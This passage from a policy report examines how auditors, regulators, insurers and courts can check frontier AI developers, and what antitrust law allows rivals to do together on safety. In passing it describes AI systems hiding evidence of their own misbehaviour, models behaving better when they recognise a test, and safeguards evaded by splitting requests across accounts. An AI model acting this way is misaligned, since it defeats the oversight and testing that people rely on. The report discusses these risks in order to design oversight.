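| Auditor of a listed American company's accounts | A committee of the company's board | The company | The committee, but the company must announce the change |
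| Pollution auditors in the Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Not the factory |

A rule that companies must announce a change of auditor places almost no burden on those with a good reason for the change. The same rule for AI evaluators would have prevented developers from dropping them quietly.

Reviewers need good security as well as independence. An organisation that works with four developers may hold secrets from all of them, which makes it an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it regarded both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. Embedding reviewers with a developer reduces this risk, because they can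 work on the developer's own machines and don't have to take copies away.

### When the law requires an audit

A legal requirement would stop a developer from declining a review. Illinois was the first American state to impose such a requirement on large frontier developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York's legislators passed a similar requirement in 2025 but later dropped it.

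If models keep improving at twice their old pace, the year between audits will bring as much progress as two years used to, and the model that the auditor examined may no longer be the most capable one in use. There may also be too few competent auditors. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks and covered one subject, so a team working at that speed could complete only four such assessments a year.

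Under the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, licensed verification bodies would check developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would also require risk-management frameworks and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors want uniform national rules instead of differing state ones, so it could displace the Illinois audits.

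Licensing would let the government exclude incompetent auditors and take away the licence of one that approved everything. But if developers could choose their own auditor, they could still choose the most lenient licence holder. Assigning auditors at random, as in Gujarat, would prevent this, although a developer should be able to object to an auditor that also works for a rival.

The FRONTIER Act has made little progress. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the act before its term ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Obernolte's party will lose control of the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation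 In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on frontier models, but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who could now return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework in which independent auditors would verify that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a model. Developers would have to give the auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. That would improve on current practice, in which Anthropic could refuse METR's individual requests.

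An auditor also needs reliable records and something definite to audit. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) criticises the FRONTIER Act for lacking truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. For example, a note from the week of OpenAI's early warning in May 2026 would show what the team knew then, while an account written in August might be influenced by what everyone had learned since. METR warned in October that AI systems may start to hide evidence of their own misbehaviour, so developers should protect their logs from the models as well as from people.

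Cotra has a more basic doubt about auditing. An accountant can compare a company's stated cash with its bank balance, but developers' claims about the risk of losing control are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and nobody has settled how to measure that risk. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, than check existing claims. Her warning is fair, because legislators might otherwise get annual certificates that mean very little. But some claims are specific enough to check now. An auditor could establish whether a developer ran its monitors during every test, or whether it counted a missing survey response as a "no".

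### Rooms, remote access and proofs

The simplest technical protection is a secure room where reviewers read documents on the developer's computers and can't take copies away. Lawyers have long used similar rooms to inspect secret source code in patent cases. METR's staff at Anthropic have a more generous arrangement, with office space and access to internal systems. A secure room protects the documents, but reviewers can't tell whether they are complete. A reviewer who has never heard of a worrying test won't ask to see its results, which is one reason METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff.

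With controlled remote access, a reviewer sends tasks to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights and can limit or record what the reviewer does. The reviewer can observe the model's behaviour directly, but has to trust that the developer connected the right model, since it could provide a more cautious version for testing than the one it sells.

Cryptography could settle that particular doubt. In November 2026 Anthropic and collaborators from several universities and companies released FlashProve, which they describe in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). It works roughly like this:

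1. The developer computes a commitment, a kind of mathematical fingerprint of the model's weights, and publishes it. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint.
2. The model answers a request.
3. The developer computes a proof that a model with this fingerprint produced this answer.
4. The reviewer checks the proof against the fingerprint on an ordinary processor.

The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the fingerprint takes about 39 minutes to compute and then covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) is about 19 megabytes, and a reviewer can check it in about 17 seconds.

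Making the proofs is the expensive part, at about 72 times the computing cost of running the model normally. A company that needs 1,000 chips to serve its customers would need some 72,000 to prove every answer. But a reviewer could ask for proofs of only a few answers, chosen at random after the developer had sent them. If the developer had secretly used another model for 5% of its answers, the chance that a sample of 100 would include at least one of them is

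1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99.4%

Safety tests are small enough to prove in full. Suppose a model tries 40 times to break into a test hospital network and processes 100,000 tokens in each attempt. FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens a second on one chip, so proving all 4 million tokens would take about ten hours. This estimate is optimistic, because the published speed is for short requests and a developer's best model may be larger than Maverick.

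A valid proof still wouldn't show that the test was sound. The developer could run the 40 attempts ten times and hand over proofs only for the most reassuring set. The reviewer would have to choose the tasks, fix the number of attempts beforehand and require a proof for each one. The reviewer also couldn't tell from the proofs whether the developer had a more dangerous, undisclosed model.

FlashProve also faces practical obstacles. It uses a version of Maverick that works in whole numbers, while companies normally run models with arithmetic that rounds off numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. A developer would therefore have to serve the whole-number version or accept looser checks that prove less. The team's mathematical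 proofs of important security properties also don't automatically extend to the faster checking program that people would use day to day. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses* reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to adopt the system.

| Method | What a reviewer can establish | What remains uncertain | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
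| Secure room | The contents of the documents the developer provides | Whether the developer held anything back | In regular use |
| Controlled remote access | How a model behaves on the reviewer's own tests | Whether customers get the same model | In regular use |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model gave a particular answer | Whether the tests were good and the developer declared all its models | Research prototype |

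FlashProve would have made little difference to the dispute over METR's report. It could have proved to METR that an unreleased model achieved its reported test scores, without exposing the weights. But METR's readers had no particular reason to think Anthropic had faked the scores. They lacked the evidence about what was causing the acceleration and what might slow it down, and Anthropic would have had the same reasons to remove that evidence even if every number in it had come with a proof.

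## How can a duty be written so that it does not expose a firm's secrets?

No law specified what Anthropic had to show METR or what readers had to be told, so the two organisations decided between themselves. Legislators could settle such questions in advance, and their wording of a developer's duty largely determines how much information has to leave the company. For example, a developer can report a test result with a single number but may need hundreds of pages to justify a release.

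Suppose a developer has trained a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, including the programs that run hospital networks. Security teams want the model to repair the flaws, and criminals want it to exploit them. The developer plans to give verified security teams the model's full abilities and make it refuse everyone else. The developer wants to keep rivals from learning how it trained the model and how its safeguards recognise an attacker. It also has a list of unrepaired flaws that the model has found, which it should keep from the public whether or not it has rivals.

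### Require a result

A law could limit how often the model helps the wrong people:

> The developer may release the model only if an official tester, making realistic attempts to get help with attacks, succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts.

The numerical standards that Musser recommends have the advantage of revealing almost nothing to rivals. The tester writes the questions and keeps them secret. The developer gives the tester an account to use the model, but never has to explain how it trained the model or how the safeguards work. Officials receive a score.

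Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, call this kind of rule performance-based and argue that it works well when the government can measure the result accurately and cheaply. Harmful help is harder to measure than chimney smoke, because a criminal and a hospital's own security team might both ask the model to find the flaw in a program, and only the security team has permission. A model that refused both would pass the test, so the law would need a second requirement, such as helping verified security teams with at least 95% of their legitimate requests.

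The tester also needs a lot of attempts. If each attempt had exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be

0.999^3000 ≈ 5%

So the tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a single success to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit. The attempts have to differ from each other, because 3,000 versions of one trick test little more than that trick. A criminal who made 1,000 different attempts on a model exactly at the limit would still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The test should therefore cover the whole service, including whether the developer closes an account after the fiftieth attempt.

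Companies can also build products to pass a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A model might also behave better when it recognises a test, even if nobody at the company intended this. A limit that applies at release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was still testing.

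### Require a process and keep the records

A duty can apply earlier if it covers how the developer works:

> The developer must identify how the model could cause or assist an attack at each stage of its development and use, set a limit and a control for each danger, correct every breach, and keep dated records of these steps for government inspectors.

Coglianese and Lazer call this management-based regulation, and one of their examples is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria, and companies sometimes have to ship meat before laboratory results arrive. Since the 1990s, regulators have required each company to work out where its food could become contaminated, set a limit at each point where it can prevent contamination, and record whether it stayed within the limits. Inspectors can read essentially all of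 these records.

For the flaw-finding model, one such point is the start of a cybersecurity test, and the limit might be that the monitors must already be running. With records like these from OpenAI for the spring and summer of 2026, an inspector could have found the warning in late May and the tests that ran without monitoring. The inspector wouldn't have needed to know how OpenAI trained its agents, and the records could have stayed in OpenAI's building.

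Coglianese and Lazer think this approach suits industries where results are hard to measure and where companies differ too much, or technology changes too fast, for regulators to prescribe one method. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applies it to AI. The Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025) summarises Coglianese and Crum's view that AI is too varied and changeable for fixed rules. The few frontier developers are fairly similar, so for them the argument depends mostly on the speed of change.

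Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less. The state keeps the plans confidential and doesn't make companies carry them out. In one survey, about 80% of plants still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But using fewer chemicals often saves money, whereas an AI developer saves very little by stopping strangers from using its model to attack a hospital. So a law on AI would have to make developers follow their plans.

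That can discourage a company from planning at all, as an example from Coglianese and Lazer shows. Suppose a company thinks that a planning exercise has a 10% chance of finding a change that would save it $1 million. The exercise is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will go ahead if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of finding a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would then make the company spend $2 million on it. On average, the company now loses $100,000 even before it pays for the exercise, so it prefers not to look. The law therefore has to require companies to do the planning as well as to act on what they find.

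A developer can also find a danger and not disclose it. Suppose an engineer notices that an attacker can get past the model's safeguards by splitting a request across ten accounts, and that fixing this would be expensive. A government inspector would probably never find the flaw. The rule relies on the developer's knowledge, but the dangers that only the developer knows about are the easiest for it to hide. Whistleblower protection, some independent testing, and heavy penalties for failing to disclose a known danger would help.

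Inspectors may also be unable to judge whether a firm's safety plan is adequate. Three years after the food rules began to apply to American fish processors, most still had plans that didn't comply. Inspectors came once a year, and on about half of their visits the production line they had chosen wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Meat plants always had inspectors on site, but they lacked the expertise to judge a plant's plan and could check only whether the plant followed it. An AI inspectorate would also have trouble hiring people with enough expertise, because it would have to recruit from the same small group as the developers.

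A company can also keep careful records of the wrong things. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge despite formal compliance. They want companies to document their trade-offs and the reasons for them. In the example, the developer would have to write down why it had not fixed the ten-account trick, and might be embarrassed enough by its reasons to fix it.

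### Require a safety case

An inspector who reads records has to find the fault. A regulator could instead make the developer prove its point:

> The developer may release the model only after a regulator has accepted a written argument, supported by evidence, that the release will not materially increase successful attacks on software. The developer must keep that argument up to date for as long as anyone uses the model.

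Engineers call such an argument a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. For the flaw-finding model, the main claim might rest on four smaller ones:

- Only verified security teams can use the model's full abilities.
- The safeguards stop everyone else from getting the same help.
- The developer detects misuse and stops it before it does serious damage.
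- Thieves can't get the model's weights.

The developer then has to support each claim with evidence and explain why it is enough. To judge the second claim, the regulator would need to know how the safeguards work and which attacks have got past them. Of the five duties, this one puts the most sensitive information into one file, which rivals and criminals would want to steal. The regulator could reduce the risk of theft by reading the most sensitive parts at the developer's office. If officials leaked a trade secret, an arbitrator could set the compensation, as in the pesticide scheme.

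*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that only a few developers have used safety cases so far, and only for partial or specific risks. It leaves open whether safety cases suit a technology that changes so quickly.

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think AI researchers use the name without following enough of the method. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them. In the example, the developer might report that its testers failed to get past the safeguards in 3,000 attempts. That shows little unless the developer can explain why criminals with more time, and perhaps better ideas, would also fail.

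They also criticise safety cases that consider only the moment of release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests at the end are only part of the evidence. AI safety cases too often show only that the developer looked for problems in the finished model and found none. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers might have to submit a case before a large training run begins, and that regulators might eventually have to approve it. That would cover accidents during testing. But nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the early case would have to be mostly about security, monitoring and when to stop.

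The most likely failure is what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a company decides to release a product and then writes a document to justify the decision. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worries that the format is bad for clear thinking, and he would rather developers concentrated on gathering evidence. A regulator could guard against paper safety by requiring the case to include the strongest evidence against release. The regulator would also need enough skilled staff to reject a bad case and enough political support to delay a product worth billions.

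### Make the developer pay, and show the court why

A law can also leave the precautions to the developer and make it pay if they fail:

> A developer that sells the model must compensate anyone injured because the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If the developer withholds relevant evidence, the court will presume that the model was defective.

This is close to the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Models that went on sale before then stay under the 1985 directive.

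Suppose a criminal uses the model to break into a French hospital, and a patient dies because doctors can't read her records. Her family sues the developer. If the family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must keep the order necessary and proportionate, and consider the developer's interest in its trade secrets. According to the law firm CMS, a company can't defeat an order just because the information is confidential. But the court can protect the information during and after the case, for example by closing a hearing or limiting who may read a document. The family's lawyers and experts would normally still see some of the information.

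If the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the model was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. The court also presumes that the defect caused the death if such defects typically cause that kind of harm. The criminal's part in the death doesn't reduce what the developer owes, as long as a defect in the model also contributed.

These rules may protect trade secrets too well. If the family's claim is worth €2 million and the developer thinks its training records would be worth €5 billion to a rival, the developer will probably withhold the records and pay. The family gets its money, but nobody learns whether the model was safe. A developer that never tested the model also has no test records to disclose. The family could then argue that the case is too technical to prove in the ordinary way, and the court would presume a defect if the family showed that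 one was likely. A separate duty to keep records would give the family a much better chance of winning.

The directive also doesn't cover most of the damage that a flaw-finding model would do. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. The hospital couldn't recover the cost of three days of cancelled operations under the directive, though it might be able to under national law. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity.

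A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a lot for a new kind of ability, although countries can remove it for particular product categories if the public interest justifies it. The defence would be weak in this example because the developer knew the model could find serious flaws.

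### Make the developer buy insurance

An insurer can inspect before anyone is hurt, and has a financial reason to do it well:

> The developer may release the model only while an independent insurer, with the right to inspect its safeguards at any time, covers it for at least $2 billion of damage from cyberattacks.

The insurer sees whatever it needs to set a price, while everyone else sees only a certificate. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines whether this would reduce harm. (He works for a company that insures AI systems, though it didn't pay for the study.) Insurance can make a company more careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents. It reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions more than offset that carelessness.

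Trout expects a badly designed insurance law to do almost nothing. If the law required many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for every sort of harm but allowed exclusions, insurers would exclude catastrophes and mostly wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would buy their policies from subsidiaries that insure only their parent company and have little reason to challenge it.

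Trout would apply the law only to the few developers at the frontier, require about $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes, and ban those subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers are unlikely to sell such a policy. From his conversations with insurers, he expects a few to offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a premium of about 6% to 10% of that amount, but very few to go much beyond $500 million. The government would therefore have to push developers to form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or make insurance companies share the risk in a pool.

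If the price were 10%, the flaw-finding developer would pay $200 million a year for $2 billion of cover. If the insurer lowered the price to 7% in return for better safeguards, the developer would save $60 million a year, and the insurer would not have to publish anything about the safeguards. The price would also provide the estimate of risk that the Hand formula lacks, though that estimate could easily be wrong. Trout finds that insurers have priced nuclear accidents and cyberattacks fairly well but were completely unprepared for terrorism in 2001. It is easier to foresee that criminals will want a model that finds software flaws.

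There are two good reasons to doubt that insurance would work well in this case. First, Trout acknowledges that insurers have more trouble reducing deliberate crime than accidents. Second, an insurer makes money when fewer claims succeed, even if the number of attacks doesn't fall, so it could advise the developer to keep fewer records. Because courts in negligence cases look at what the rest of the industry does, an insurer that covered every developer might even prefer the industry's standards to stay low. Trout thinks stricter liability would leave less room for such tactics.

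Trout prefers a mutual to a pool because mutuals tend to do more to prevent losses. He suggests that developers could occasionally lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies do. But competing developers would own the mutual, and an engineer from one of them might study another's safeguards. A pool owned by insurers would probably keep secrets better, even if it did less to improve safety.

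Two billion dollars is also much less than the worst attacks could cost. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the amount of insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that this cap doesn't limit the harm.

### Which duty reveals the least?

| Duty | What the developer must do | What leaves the company | Who receives it | How the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
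| **Required result** | Keep harmful help below a limit | A test score | An official tester | The test misses what criminals try, or the model behaves better in tests |
| **Required process** | Find dangers, control them and keep records | Very little, if inspectors read the records on site | Government inspectors | The developer hides dangers that only it knows about |
| **Safety case** | Persuade a regulator before release | The full argument and its evidence | The regulator | The developer writes the case to justify a decision it has already made |
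| **Liability** | Compensate people the model injures | Evidence relevant to the claim | The court, and usually the victim's lawyers | The developer pays to keep its secret, or victims can't trace the harm |
| **Insurance** | Buy cover and admit the insurer's inspectors | Whatever the insurer needs to set a price | The insurer | The insurer reduces claims without reducing attacks |

Requiring a result reveals the least about a firm's secrets, but it doesn't cover the months before release. Requiring a process does, and the two work well together. American food regulators already combine them by testing meat for *E. coli* and salmonella and inspecting companies' plans. For the flaw-finding model, a confidential test at release and a set of dated records would provide a good deal of protection while very little information left the firm.

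A full safety case requires more work from both the developer and the regulator, so it makes sense to reserve it for models with alarming test results, which would include this one. Liability is worth having in any case, because it gives the developer a reason to deal with dangers that officials missed, and the records would make it easier to enforce. Compulsory insurance is the least certain of the five, since it depends on an insurer that doesn't exist yet.

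### Secret ingredients and reactor inspections

American law has dealt with hazards that involve trade secrets before. Under federal workplace rules, a chemical manufacturer may keep an ingredient's identity secret, but the product's safety sheet must still describe the ingredient's dangers and disclose that the manufacturer has withheld its identity. If a doctor needs to know the ingredient to give emergency treatment, the manufacturer must reveal it immediately and can ask for a confidentiality agreement afterwards. Outside an emergency, a health professional must first explain the need in writing and agree to confidentiality.

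The organisation that maintains a flawed program is in much the same position as the doctor. If the model finds a flaw, the duty could require the developer to tell the maintainer in confidence. If someone uses the model to attack a hospital, the duty could require the developer to tell the hospital at once what the attacker asked for and received. Neither the maintainer nor the hospital needs to know how the developer trained the model.

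The comparison with chemicals is imperfect in three ways. First, the maintainer might be a competitor, such as Google or Microsoft, which train models of their own, whereas a doctor doesn't sell chemicals. From a flaw report, the maintainer would learn what the rival's model can do, though not how to build one. Second, a chemical's name is useful to a doctor because toxicologists have studied its effects on the body, but a list of training data wouldn't help a hospital recover from an attack. Third, a doctor treats one patient, while 10,000 hospitals may run the same faulty program. Telling all of them about a flaw would be nearly the same as telling the criminals, so most of them should hear about it only when a repair is ready.

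The nuclear industry went further and had its members inspect each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all, so they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and gives each operator a confidential assessment. According to Trout, INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but the industry's mutual insurer accepts only INPO members and uses the inspections to help set its prices. Once, when peer pressure failed, INPO broke confidentiality and passed damaging information to the federal regulator, which led to the dismissal of a plant owner's chief executive.

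Trout considers this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but nuclear operators had much less to lose by letting other operators in. Most of them were local monopolies when they founded INPO, so a well-run plant in one state took no customers from a plant in another. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn things worth billions. Reactors also stay much the same for decades, which gives inspectors time to learn what good operation looks like, while a developer may replace its best model within months. Finally, INPO is backed by a regulator that can shut a plant down. Frontier developers in the United States don't need a licence to operate, so no agency can stop them by withdrawing one.

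### What must always be public?

A developer could fulfil all five duties and still not be trusted, because outsiders cannot tell a check they can't see from no check at all. This objection is serious, especially after a year in which several companies' first accounts of their own failures turned out to be too favourable. But neither precedent relies on secrecy alone. Anyone who works with a chemical can read about its dangers, and the federal nuclear regulator publishes findings from its own reactor inspections even though INPO's report cards stay private.

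Outsiders don't need every detail to distinguish a real check from a sham. At a minimum, they need to know:

- the exact wording of the duty, including any numerical limit;
- which version of the model the checker examined, and when;
- who the checker was, who chose and paid them, and what access the developer refused;
- the result, including any earlier failures;
- any serious incidents, even if nobody was hurt;
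- any exemption that the regulator granted.

For the flaw-finding model, this could fit on one page. The page might include the results of a government laboratory's tests, in which it tried 3,000 times in March to get harmful help and failed each time, and the fact that an earlier version had given such help nine times. It might also include the developer's refusal to show its training records and the two incidents that have occurred since release. A rival would learn roughly how good the safeguards are, but nothing about how to build them. The laboratory could delay publishing a failure until the developer had fixed the weakness.

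A passing result means much less if the developer doesn't also publish earlier failures, though this may be the disclosure developers object to most. A model that helps attackers once in 800 attempts is over the limit, and it would pass a test of 3,000 attempts only about 2% of the time. If the developer could run the test 20 times and publish only the best result, the model would have about a 38% chance of passing at least once.

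The public also needs a way to judge the checker. Once a laboratory has replaced its test questions, it can publish most of the old ones so that independent researchers can judge their quality. A regulator that accepts a safety case could publish the claims in it without the evidence. Readers couldn't tell whether the evidence was convincing, but they could see if the developer had made no claim about protecting the model's weights from theft.

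## May rivals share safety information or agree to slow down?

Regulators and auditors usually check one developer at a time. But a weakness that one developer finds in its model may also exist in its rivals' models, and a developer may be willing to delay a dangerous product only if its rivals delay theirs. American antitrust law allows competitors some cooperation on these problems, but they could owe billions of dollars in damages if they agree to hold back products.

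### Agreements to compete less

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Suppose four developers each release a better model every six months, because any that waited longer would lose customers. If all four agreed to release one a year instead, they could spend less on research and still charge $20 a month, because their customers would have no better model to switch to. A developer that slows down alone doesn't break this rule, because it has made no agreement.

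Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without asking whether they did harm or had a good purpose. The main examples are fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harmed competition. The defendants can then show that it had benefits, such as a new product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can answer that the defendants could have achieved the same benefits with a less restrictive agreement.

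An agreement to delay products looks much like a limit on output, though a court might not condemn it outright. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se. The Court ruled against the NCAA, but it applied the rule of reason to the limit on televised college football because sports teams have to agree on some rules to have a product at all. AI developers can make models without each other, so they would find it harder to use this exception.

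Private plaintiffs can recover three times what they lost. If an illegal delay cost 10 million subscribers $5 each, the developers would owe $150 million.

### The engineers who said competition was dangerous

Developers would presumably defend a joint delay on grounds of safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one, so clients couldn't compare prices. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. Without asking whether this was true, the Court called the argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the Court's view, Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and only Congress could make an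 exception.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks judges would probably be just as unwilling to accept the argument that AI is too dangerous for competition. He thinks they might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that starts only when a model fails a test, because an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never dealt with the developers. But this could also count against the developers, because courts applying the rule of reason look mainly for benefits to competition and customers, and a hospital that has never bought the model is not a customer. The engineering society's ban on competitive bidding was also defended as protecting people who hadn't hired the engineer, such as drivers on a badly designed bridge, and the court still rejected it.

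The decision stops competitors from defending an agreement by arguing that less competition is safer, but it doesn't forbid them to work on safety together.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Suppose a developer discovers that an oddly formatted request makes its model plan an attack on a hospital network, and suspects that other companies' models have the same weakness. The developer could warn its rivals, ask them to test each other's models, agree with them on a test that every model should pass, or agree with them that nobody will release a new model for three months.

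| Cooperation | How it could harm competition | Legal risk | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning each other of a weakness | Hardly at all, if the warning is purely technical | Low | The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of 2025 |
| Testing each other's models | Testers may learn a rival's plans | Low for released models, moderate for unreleased ones | OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation of 2025 |
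| Adopting a common safety standard | Members may exclude a rival, or agree not to exceed the standard | Moderate | European carmakers' agreement on emissions |
| Delaying products together | Customers wait longer for better products | High | The slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in 2026 |

Sharing a warning carries the least antitrust risk of these. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said antitrust shouldn't be a barrier to sharing legitimate cybersecurity information. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains they meant technical details, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, rather than prices, costs or business plans. A description of the odd request would easily count as this kind of technical detail.

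In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details of how the agreement works. If members share only technical warnings, the legal risk is small. SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and every start-up are not members, so a weakness in their models could go unreported.

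Sharing information about distillation is riskier. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified in 2026 that because of antitrust concerns, members had been very cautious even about discussing how to identify it, and had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which quotes him, mentions clues that companies could exchange, such as suspicious accounts and patterns of behaviour. Companies need to share only those clues to identify distillers, but countering them might mean agreeing to turn away the same customers, which is much closer to a boycott.

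Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, wouldn't comment on the arrangement but said his staff monitored such things.

In their 2025 joint evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, using only models that were already public. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention. They may also not have wanted to show a competitor an unfinished product. Sharing unreleased models is the sort of exchange that worries antitrust lawyers, because a developer that learned of a rival's product before its release could change its own prices or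 release dates. An outside evaluator could avoid the problem by testing both models and telling each company only about its own.

A common standard lets customers compare products and makes careless companies stand out, but competitors can abuse it, for example by writing it to exclude a rival. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit heard that a private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against approval, and the proposal narrowly failed. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that a maker of plastic conduit could sue. AI companies could do something similar by adopting a safety test that no open-weight model could pass.

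Competitors may also collude to do no better than a standard requires. Loupia (2026) notes in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that the European Union fined carmakers for agreeing not to go beyond its emissions rules. They had the technology to clean exhaust gases more thoroughly, and the agreement removed any pressure to use it. So developers that agree on a minimum level of safety should each stay free to exceed it and to decide for themselves when to release a model that meets it.

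### The better a pause works, the riskier it is

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* is the best-known plan for delaying products together. Under this plan, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

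Felstead compares several ways developers might stop. If each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, the legal risk is small, but the developers may not stop. If they sign a contract with each other to stop, a court might condemn it outright as a limit on output. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold up another company's product.

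For a pause to work, developers would need to know that the others had promised to stop, that somebody was checking, and that anyone who cheated would be penalized. A plaintiff could use all of this to prove that they had an agreement, which makes such a pause legally dangerous.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that courts would view a promise to slow down together very differently from a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable. The research promise is much safer legally, but it would do little about the race between developers, because a careful developer could still lose customers while it waited.

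### New guidelines and the July bill

The Justice Department and the FTC published general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000, withdrew them as outdated in December 2024, and asked the public in February 2026 what should replace them. RAND and several other research groups asked for guidance on AI security. But the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*. Their view matters because states can bring their own antitrust cases, whatever the federal agencies decide.

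Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July that goes further than guidance could. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could share information or help each other to deal with certain AI security risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI in order to reduce those risks. The bill covers:

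- theft, distillation or military use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security;
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or switch off an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these;
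- weak security that could lead to any of these, or that benefits one of the four countries.

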